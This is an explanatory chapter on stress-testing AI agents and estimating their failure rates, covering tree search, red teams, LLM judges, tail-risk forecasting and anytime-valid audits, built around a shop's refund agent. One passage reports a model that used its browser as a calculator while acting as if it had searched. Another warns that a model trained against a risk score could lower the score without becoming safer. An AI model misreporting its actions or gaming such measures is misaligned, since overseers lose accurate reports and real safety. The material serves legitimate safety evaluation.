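The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding up the step rewards ranks failing runs by probability. The tester uses the miss distance to tell which runs without a failure came closest to one.

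Suppose the shop simulates one refund conversation and defines failure as a second refund. The tester controls three things. The confirmation arrives (97%) or gets lost (3%), the customer waits (80%) or asks again (20%), and the payment record is current (90%) or out of date (10%). The bonus is 10. The miss distance is 20 if the agent never considers a second refund, and 10 if it starts one but then finds the first. Four of the eight possible runs look like this:

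| Confirmation | Customer | Payment record | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Result | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | Waits | Current | 69.84% | −0.36 | Never considered, −20 | −20.36 |
| Lost | Waits | Current | 2.16% | −3.84 | Started, −10 | −13.84 |
| Lost | Asks again | Out of date | 0.06% | −7.42 | Second refund, +10 | 2.58 |
| Lost | Waits | Out of date | 0.24% | −6.03 | Second refund, +10 | 3.97 |

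The tester reports the last run, and the shop learns that a lost confirmation and a slow payment record are enough to cause the failure, even without an impatient customer.

The bonus and the miss distance have to be large compared with the penalties for improbable steps. With no bonus and a miss distance of 5, the uneventful first run would total −5.36 and the most likely failure would total −6.03, so the tester would learn not to disturb the agent.

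Eight runs are few enough to try them all. An aircraft encounter can last 50 steps, each with a continuous range of disturbances, so the tester has to decide where to look. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method also common in game-playing programs. It keeps a tree of the sequences tried so far, with the average reward that followed each choice. At a branching point it takes the option with the highest value of

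average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of times the tester has reached that point and n is the number of times it took that option. The second term favours neglected options, and the constant c sets how strongly. Once a run leaves the known tree, the tester finishes it with random disturbances and then updates the averages along the path.

Suppose the shop's tester has done 20 runs. It lost the confirmation in 16 of them, with an average reward of −5, and let it arrive in the other 4, with an average of −22. With c = 10, the two options score about −0.7 and −13.3, so the tester loses the confirmation again. With c = 50, they score about 16.6 and 21.3, so it lets the confirmation arrive.

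The method needs only a simulator that can replay a run exactly, not access to the system's internals. A related method, *Backward Monte Carlo Tree Search*, starts from the unsafe outcome and searches for what could have come before it, much like a bank's reverse stress test.

### Aircraft and cars

Lee and colleagues used a tree search to look for failures in 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs for each. They counted a failure when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of the encounters. Given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none. In 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs for each, the tree search found a failure in 25.

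Most of the failures required an unlucky combination of events, such as two aircraft crossing in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot takes to respond. One three-aircraft failure pointed to a fault in the design. The aircraft exchange messages in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and held the same climb rate. The development team already knew about the problem and was working on it.

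The 18% is not a collision rate, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to cause trouble and then searched for the worst outcomes. In a separate simulation of nearly six million encounters with a later version of ACAS X, aircraft came that close about 0.017% of the time. A search that finds no failure doesn't show that the encounter was safe, because the search may have missed one.

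The same team also ran ACAS X and the older system side by side and rewarded the tester for making one fail when the other did not. Across 2,700 starting positions, the tester found cases where only ACAS X failed from 10 positions, and cases where only the older system failed from 22. When a vendor replaces a model, a company could use this kind of search to look directly for failures that the old model avoided.

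Testers need to define failure carefully. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) describes tests of a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing, in which any collision counted as a failure. In two of the three set-ups, the search found collisions that were the pedestrian's fault, which gave the car's designers nothing to fix. In the other, it exposed a real flaw in the car, which ignored people until they had stepped off the kerb. If the shop counts every angry customer as a failure, its search will also turn up customers whom the agent was right to refuse.

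### Language models and agents

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) tested language models that drove a simulated car. The tester could remove sensor readings, add noise or change the prompt, for a total of 240 settings. Because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, they asked the model five times in each setting and stored the answers. There is often no obvious way to measure how close a language model came to failing, so one of the tester's rewards measured how much the five answers disagreed. Trying all the settings in 20 traffic situations takes 24,000 model calls and can cost more than $100.

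In Chakraborty and colleagues' full search, 45% of the settings produced at least three different driving decisions. In their partial searches, which covered about a quarter of the settings, the figure was 43% to 45% of the settings visited. They conclude that the partial searches do nearly as well as the full one. But about 45% of a randomly chosen quarter should also produce that many decisions, so on this measure the guidance added nothing. Failures may have been too common for a guided search to help.

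*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-service agents, which is closer to the shop's problem. It starts with 24 exploratory conversations, from which a language model extracts rules that the agent appears to follow. Another model call turns each rule into a plain test. The tester also writes altered tests, which combine a rule with one of 91 instructions, such as leaving out a required detail. In the retail case, 126 rules and 91 instructions make 11,466 combinations, but a run may try only 400. The tester learns which instructions tend to produce usable tests and which lead to failures.

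A human expert confirmed a fault in 12 test conversations across airline, banking, retail and telecoms agents. Ten came from altered tests and two from plain ones, although there were about as many altered tests as plain ones. Nine of the 12 were in retail.

Another comparison in the paper suggests that this success came mostly from the alterations rather than from adaptation. When random choice replaced the learning, the tester needed about 75 attempts instead of 52 to write 50 usable tests for the airline, and about 70 instead of 53 for the retailer. But the tests led to failing verdicts about equally often with or without learning, on average less than once per run. With so few failures, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

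Adaptation therefore seems to help most when failures are rare and the tester can measure whether it is getting closer to one, as it can from the distance between two aircraft. A yes-or-no verdict on a conversation gives the tester much less to learn from. The shop could provide a measure similar to miss distance by recording whether the agent looked up the wrong account, drafted a refund or sent one.

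Lin and colleagues also planted faults by changing one rule at a time. Their tests caught all eight in the airline agent but only four of eight in the retail agent. One of the missed faults was in how the agent checks a customer's identity, where a gap is especially serious for a shop.

Huang and colleagues use a tree search to find many different kinds of failure, as well as a large number of failures. The search alternates between new topics and variations on questions that a model has already got wrong, then groups the failures by type. For four models it found 10 to 19 groups of failures, compared with 2 to 6 from existing benchmarks. Some of the difference may come from the method, since variations on one question will form a tight group. The search also covers only questions with checkable answers, so it wouldn't find an agent that makes promises the shop can't keep.

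Any long search will turn up some apparent weaknesses by luck. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, guard against this by searching on half of the tasks and confirming on the other half. In one experiment, adding a planning and checking step to an agent raised its success rate by 3.75 points on the first 40 tasks, which is three extra successes in 80 runs. There was no gain on the other 40 tasks, though 40 tasks are too few to rule out a real benefit. The search also found types of task on which the advantage seemed to weaken, but when the researchers resampled the data, these types changed too much to be worth reusing. The shop should retest any weak spot on fresh tasks before it rebuilds the agent to fix it.

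### Human red teams and automated testers

A red team is a group of people who try to make a system fail, with its owner's permission. *Configurable multi-agent framework for scalable and realistic testing of llm-based agents* (2025) credits human testers with emotional variety, a sense of context and questions that adapt to the answers, but describes manual testing as slow to scale, hard to reproduce and subjective. People are also useful after a search. In the ACAS X work, researchers sorted the failures by hand and judged which ones pilots might plausibly encounter.

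Automated testers are cheap to run. Huang and colleagues spent less than $0.10 per test case on average. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests methods for removing a concept from a trained model, reports that its standard set-up cost about $0.08 per attempt and $0.19 per successful hypothesis. The version with the largest models cost more than twice as much, at $0.195 per attempt and $0.487 per success. Both versions needed about two and a half attempts per success, though the larger models' findings may have been more useful.

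These prices don't include the time people spend deciding whether a failure is real. Automated testers sometimes check for behaviour that no written policy requires, so an agent that fails may have done nothing wrong. When Lin and colleagues ran an earlier method, AgentEval, 22% to 36% of its tests were reasonable but had this problem. Some, for example, checked whether the agent asked for a missing value.

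Success on stylised exercises can also overstate how well an automated tester works on real systems. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark in which one language-model agent solved 75% of stylised security exercises but only 13% of tasks on real code, while another solved 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real-code tasks. Newer models will do better on both, but buyers of an automated tester should still ask how it performs on systems like theirs.

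A sensible arrangement for the shop is to have a few employees spend a day trying to get refunds they aren't owed, and then have an automated tester try variations of the attempts that nearly worked. *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model* (2025) treats the automated step as a planning problem, in which a language model predicts how a conversation will develop before the tester commits to it. The employees should then read the conversations the tester flags.

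### The budget of attempts

The success rate of a search depends on how many times the tester may try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows two agents that each fail on 1% of single attempts. The first fails at the same rate on every kind of request. The second fails 2% of the time on half of the kinds and never on the rest.

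| Attempts per kind of request | Equally weak everywhere | Weak on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

A vendor who reports a 1% attack success rate and a critic who reports 63% may have tested the same agent, because an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. Two agents can also have the same success rate on single attempts even if one of them is safe against half of the requests, and only repeated attempts reveal this. A tester that learns should do better than one making independent attempts, because its chance of success on each attempt rises as it goes. In tests of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X, the tree search found more failures the longer it ran.

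The failure rate also depends on what is counted. When Huang and colleagues ran a rival search method on a small Llama model, the method's final success rate was between 90% and 99%, but the model answered only 35% to 46% of the generated questions wrongly. Either figure could appear in a report as the failure rate. A usable result therefore includes the number of attempts per target, what the tester could see after each attempt, and when the tester stopped.

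The budget should also reflect a real attacker's. If the shop locks an account after five refused requests, a fraudster with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds on about 5% of accounts. The lock is therefore a useful safeguard if new accounts are hard to open.

### Who decides that a test has failed

Thousands of attempts produce more conversations than people can read, so testers usually have another language model judge them. The results then depend partly on the judge's accuracy, and the number of wrong judgments grows with the number of attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one reply out of 100, even if the system never fails.

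*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined such judges on replies produced under attack. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to four open models, using five attack methods. People then rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the rest. In a check of 90 assignments, they agreed with the hired labellers 95% of the time on whether a reply was harmful.

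One automated judge had already flagged every reply in the sample as harmful. People rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the flags were wrong. (The paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages, but its counts match its chart of ratings.) The study then tested four other judges on 2,746 replies, half of them harmful. The paper gives two figures for their average accuracy, 53% and 57%, when guessing would give 50%. Moving the threshold for a harmful verdict didn't help.

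The title overstates how bad the judges are in general. The sample leaves out every reply the first judge didn't flag, including the plain refusals that any judge should recognise. If 900 of 1,000 replies were plain refusals, a judge that recognised them all and got half of the other 100 right would be 95% accurate overall. The sample also doesn't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed. But an attack's reported success rate counts only flagged replies, so the sample is the right one for checking that rate. After the researchers corrected for false alarms, a method that relies on very many attempts fell from first place to last in one comparison.

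Searching makes the problem worse, because a tester rewarded by a judge can score well by finding the judge's mistakes. As the attacks in the study progressed, people did not rate the replies as any more harmful.

The study suggests several remedies. One is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. With a precision of 22%, a reported success rate of 90% becomes about 20%. Another is to collect several flagged replies for each request. Five flagged replies would contain at least one harmful one 71% of the time if the judge's errors were independent, but they probably aren't, since the judges did consistently badly on some topics. Keeping only the 41 requests that judges handle best raised average accuracy to 70%, but it leaves out harms that are hard to recognise, which may be the ones that matter. Adding more judges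 helped little because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

Judges do better when the rules are written down. Lin and colleagues gave a model the airline agent's policy and records, and its verdicts on test conversations agreed with a human expert's an estimated 99.4% of the time. But nearly all of those conversations were uneventful passes, and the model and the expert disagreed on two of the seven that an earlier judge had marked as failures. Across all four agents, the expert confirmed all 12 of the faults that the model accepted from the team's own tests, but only 6 of the 13 it accepted from AgentEval's. The expert was one of the paper's authors and knew which tests were the team's own.

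The shop counts refunds in its payment provider's records, so that part of the score needs no judge. The shop will still need a model to judge broken promises and rude answers. It should then confirm the failures with a second judge that was not used in the search, and have people read a random sample of the conversations that both judges passed as well as those they flagged.

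## Estimating how often a failure will happen in use

A search can show that the refund agent fails, but the shop also needs to know how often it will fail. If the agent handles 100,000 conversations a month, a failure rate of one in 1,000 means 100 failures a month, and a rate of one in a million means about one every ten months. The shop can't estimate this rate from the search results, because the tester picked conversations that were likely to go wrong.

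### When no failures appear

Suppose the shop draws n conversations at random, runs the agent on each, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Monthly failures at that rate |
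|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.1 |

If an agent's true failure rate were above 1%, it would complete 300 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. The 1% figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate, since an agent that never fails would also produce 300 clean trials.

Many published safety tests are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. For the largest of the eight test suites it reviews, which has 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would still have a 73% chance of giving no harmful responses on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

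The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two. If a shop sees one failure in 300 trials, fixes the cause and then gets no failures on the same 300 conversations, it still can't claim a bound of 1%. It needs new conversations, because it has adjusted the agent to the old ones. The bound also covers only the failures that the shop's judge detects. If the judge catches 80% of failures, the bound on the true failure rate after 300 clean trials is about 1.25%.

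The assumption testers most often break is that trials are independent. Running 30 requests ten times each gives 300 results, but if the agent always treats a given request the same way, there are only 30 trials and the bound is about 10%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes similar problems in zero or near-zero results published by AI developers. One OpenAI result counts repeated runs of a single task, one from Anthropic counts tasks on which the model had 30 tries, and Google's Gemini report counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. None of these counts can go straight into the 3/n formula. A reported 0% gives no bound without the number of trials, and it may be a small number rounded down.

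### Repeated runs of the same task

Two measures summarise what happens when a system attempts a task k times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If a system succeeds on 90% of runs, the chance that at least one of eight independent runs succeeds (pass@8) is 99.999999%, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is about 43%. Pass@k suits work where someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The shop should look at pass^k, because one correct refund doesn't undo the wrong ones.

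Testers should calculate either measure for each task separately and then average the results. If the agent always fails the same tenth of the tasks and passes the rest, its pass^8 is 90%, whereas raising its 90% average success rate to the eighth power gives 43%.

The obvious estimate of pass^k, which raises the observed success rate to the power k, is too high on average when there are few runs. For an agent whose true success rate is 90%, estimates from ten runs average about 55% instead of 43%, because a lucky streak of ten successes gives an estimate of 100%. If c of n runs succeeded, unbiased estimates are

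pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With nine successes in ten runs, pass^8 comes to 9/45, or 20%.

Even a yes-or-no verdict on a prompt can need more than one run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched the majority verdict of 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts. The majority verdict of three runs matched it on 95%.

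Finding rare failures takes far more runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safeguards. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

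An automated judge graded these answers. With 10,000 answers per request, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would by itself flag 63% of requests. The judge must have had a lower rate than that on Olmo's answers, but its errors could account for part of the rise in the other models.

Repeating conversations is also inefficient if the shop only wants its overall failure rate. A thousand different conversations run once each will give a better estimate than a hundred run ten times each.

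### From test conditions to real traffic

A failure rate under stress applies to the stressed conversations only. To get a rate for ordinary use, the shop can use the weighted sum that gives a benchmark average, with each condition's share of real traffic as its weight. Suppose the agent fails in 40% of conversations in which the refund confirmation gets lost and in 0.5% of all others, and confirmations get lost in 0.1% of conversations. Then

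0.1% × 40% + 99.9% × 0.5% = 0.04% + 0.4995% ≈ 0.54%

That is about 540 failures a month, of which 40 involve a lost confirmation. If half of the shop's test conversations had lost confirmations, the plain average failure rate in the test would be 20.25%, nearly 40 times too high.

When the shop doesn't know how often confirmations get lost, it can calculate the overall rate for a range of possibilities. If between 0.01% and 1% of confirmations get lost, the overall rate is between 0.50% and 0.90%. The shop can also work backwards to find that the overall rate reaches 1% only if about 1.3% of confirmations get lost. The payment provider can probably say whether that is realistic.

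A weighted average doesn't work for adversarial conditions, because the adversary decides how often they occur. If the agent pays out on 40% of attempts at a certain trick, a fraudster who makes 1,000 attempts a month adds 400 failures, however rare such attempts were before. The shop should therefore leave adversarial conditions out of the average. It can instead report the failure rate under the worst trick it found and the number of attempts an attacker could make.

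### Forecasts checked against real traffic

OpenAI has compared forecasts of failure rates with the rates measured after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the sample came from real traffic, it contained different situations in roughly the proportions found in use. After the release, the researchers applied the same grading to the new model's real conversations.

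They also checked a stress test, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, against the same real rates. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the stress test 54% of the time. A worse result on the hard prompts was therefore almost no guide to whether failures would become more common in use.

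Most of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but many rates barely changed from one model to the next, so the previous model's rate was often a good forecast too. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rate in only 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8.

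The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. For the shop, an unrealistic imitation of the refund tool could therefore distort the forecast more than slightly outdated traffic shares would.

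Measured misbehaviour rates go out of date. They often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. A company with no logs can start from public conversations, but using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

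The simulation can't measure very rare failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often than they occur, then correcting the estimate for this.

### Oversampling and correcting for it

The tester corrects for this with importance sampling, which weights each result by the condition's share of real use divided by its share of the test. Suppose the shop runs 2,000 conversations and loses the confirmation in half of them.

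| Condition | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Failures in 1,000 runs | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation lost | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 400 | 0.80 |
| Confirmation arrives | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 5 | 9.99 |

The weighted failures add up to 10.79, and dividing by 2,000 gives 0.54%, as before. A plain random sample of 2,000 conversations would have included about two lost confirmations, too few to learn much about them.

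In this case, though, the shop has oversampled the wrong condition, because nearly all of the estimate comes from the five ordinary failures. If chance had produced two of them, the estimate would have been 0.24%, and with ten it would have been 1.04%. Oversampling helps most when the rare condition causes most of the failures. It can't correct for a condition that the test leaves out.

Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's answers. They steer the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, and sample answers from that version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals,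 so the shop couldn't use it on a model that a vendor hosts.

They also found that rewording a request can greatly change its failure probability. For one request to Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for one of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 19%. So a precise estimate for one wording is of little use unless the shop also samples the ways customers might phrase the request.

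Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use a similar approach for systems that are almost always right. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system is 99.999% reliable takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Kim and colleagues instead learn which inputs are likely to cause failures and sample those more heavily. They found substantially different failure rates among models that were indistinguishable on standard benchmarks.

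A search for the worst cases can also keep track of probabilities if it proceeds in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself endlessly. At each stage, the tester keeps a fixed fraction of prompts with the most extreme responses, generates more prompts that are at least as bad, and repeats. If the tester keeps the worst tenth three times, and 20 of the last 100 prompts then cross the line for a failure, the estimated probability is

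0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02%

Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of a behaviour with as few as 200 model calls, and their method works on hosted models. But their prompts come from random numbers that a program turns into strings of word pieces, and the probabilities changed substantially when they used a different program. They offer the figures for comparing models on the same prompts, and say the figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

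### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures from near misses. They use a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response. A model may refuse two queries in testing, but one with a one-in-1,000 chance of a harmful answer is much closer to causing a failure than one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

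The forecast has five steps:

1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use, and estimate each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Rank the scores. About i in every m queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
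5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which log S falls in a straight line as the score rises.

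Suppose the shop tests 1,000 customer messages and estimates the chance that each one gets an undeserved refund. The highest chance is 0.1% and the tenth highest is 0.01%. The others fall on a line between them, along which −log p shrinks by the same proportion, here a quarter, each time the number of messages grows tenfold.

| Number of messages | −log p | Expected chance for the riskiest message |
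|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

No message in the test had more than a one-in-1,000 chance of getting the refund, but the shop should expect one message in a million to have about a one-in-18 chance.

The same line also gives the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). As with repeated attacks, this chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause a failure.

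### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on two Claude models and the versions of those models before safety training, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

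The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by a factor of ten at most, the rest must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. The probabilities were tiny, and no average error exceeded two percentage points, so these misses would matter mainly when a very large number of people ask.

In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, because estimating a probability of one in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of answers per query. This method misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only about 1.5-fold, and the forecast correctly predicted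 75% of the time whether any query's probability would exceed one half.

The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, that the tail stays straight well beyond the tested range, and that the top ten scores are typical of the worst queries in use. Jones and colleagues did not study adaptive attackers or changes in what users ask. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires six.

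### Later tests of the forecast

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their own estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. They had 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and used a random 30% to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, and nearly every request in it also had rewordings in the first.

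Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, ran a harder test on real prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat dataset. They measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word, for 11 open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the typical true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

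These factors came from only 44 test prompts, fewer than half of the smallest set that Jones and colleagues used, and the first word of a reply is a crude measure of harm. On other measures, Schwarzer and Niekum found the opposite error. When they used 5,000 WildChat prompts to forecast results for 50,000, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores, including toxicity and reply length. The method can therefore err either way, so a company can't make it safe by always adding the same margin.

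Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. A tail that curves can make it too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the test set lacks a rare kind of query that is much riskier than the rest. If such queries make up 0.32% of traffic, a random sample of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none, while 891 real queries have a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the sample contains none, the line is fitted only to ordinary queries. For instance, the shop's forecast from 1,000 polite customers would not account for an organised fraudster.

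Researchers have proposed training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. They warn that a model trained against a risk score might lower the score without becoming safer, and recommend checking the model with measurements that the training didn't use.

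### Audits that can stop at any time

The methods above mostly assume that the tester decides in advance what to sample and how much. In practice, testers often look at a few cases, follow up on whatever seems weak, and stop once they find a problem. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to draw valid conclusions from this kind of test.

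A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tester fixes the number of cases beforehand, as Xu and Wu did with their 50 runs per item. A tester who checks the result after every case and stops only when it is significant is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Just ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance to about 19%. Testing many kinds of request also raises it. A tester who tries 20 independent kinds, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

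Zhou and colleagues replace the significance test with a series of bets. They define a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a certain share of inputs, such as 5%, and on which the system's accuracy is below a threshold, such as 85%. The auditor starts with $1 and bets that such a group exists. Before each case, the auditor picks a group, draws a case from it at random, and stakes all the money on terms like these:

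- if the system fails, multiply the money by 0.35/0.15, or about 2.33
- if the system succeeds, multiply the money by 0.65/0.85, or about 0.76

The numerators are the chances of failure and success if the group's accuracy is 65%, which is the auditor's guess. The denominators are the chances at the 85% threshold. If the accuracy really is 85%, the money changes on average by a factor of

0.15 × 2.33 + 0.85 × 0.76 = 1

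so the bet is fair. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses on average. When there is no failure mode, no way of choosing groups or stopping times can therefore make the auditor richer on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches $20 to one in 20. An auditor who declares a failure mode on reaching $20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however many times they check the total.

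If the shop's auditor bets on requests with typing errors and the agent fails on five of the first nine, the money grows to about $23.65 and the auditor can stop. If the agent's true accuracy on such requests is 90%, the money shrinks by about 8% per case on average.

The auditor can make the bets pay better by updating the guess of 65% as results come in. The auditor can also divide the initial dollar among bets that start at different times, so that losses before the auditor has found a weak group don't use up all the money.

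A system passes the audit through the opposite bet, that the groups the auditor has settled on meet the threshold. This bet can begin only after a set number of cases, because the auditor might still find a weakness before then. Passing means that this auditor did not find a failure mode. It is evidence about the system as a whole only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that exists.

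Zhou and colleagues measured the method's power, meaning its ability to detect real failure modes, by simulating a system that answers 448 graduate-level science questions. They set the system's accuracy to at least 85% in biology and physics, and lowered it by different amounts in chemistry.

| Degradation | Accuracy in chemistry |
|---|---|
| Large | 25% to 40% |
| Medium | 50% to 75% |
| Small | 60% to 77% |
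| None | 92% to 96% |

Each audit was run 100 times, with a limit of 250 cases. The adaptive auditor was a small group of neural networks that learned from each result which questions the system was likely to get wrong. Among the adaptive methods, the one with both refinements had the highest power. Auditors that sampled evenly across subjects or decided beforehand where to look did much worse than the adaptive ones and frequently passed a system that had a failure mode. An auditor given the location of the weakness in advance could detect it in as few as 15 to 25 cases. When the system had no failure mode, the methods passed it at high rates.

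Chemistry made up 42% of the questions, so the weak area was large and easy to find. Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on a real system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 kinds of fact. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the kinds with the lowest agreement, and the method with both refinements again had the highest power.

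The guarantee depends on drawing cases at random within the chosen group. If the shop's auditor writes the nastiest message they can think of each time, the bets are no longer fair, because even a group with 95% accuracy contains some messages on which the agent fails. The auditor can use such messages to get ideas for groups, but the bets have to be on messages drawn at random from each group.

The audit also doesn't give a failure rate. Reaching $20 shows that the agent's accuracy on some group is below 85%, but the cases tested to get there overrepresent the agent's weaknesses. To estimate how often these failures would happen in use, the shop would draw a new random sample from the weak group, measure the failure rate on it, and multiply that rate by the group's share of real conversations.

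## Combining results when many systems can fail together

A company that runs several AI systems needs to know how often they fail at once, as well as how often each one fails. Suppose the invoice company adds two more systems, one to check staff expenses and one to approve customer credits. When one of the three stops working, the clerk takes over its urgent cases, which adds 15 checks a day per failed system. The clerk normally gets 40 checks a day and has time for 60, so each system passes a test in which it alone goes down. But if all three run on the same supplier's model and the supplier has an outage, the clerk gets 85 checks a day and falls 25 further behind each day.

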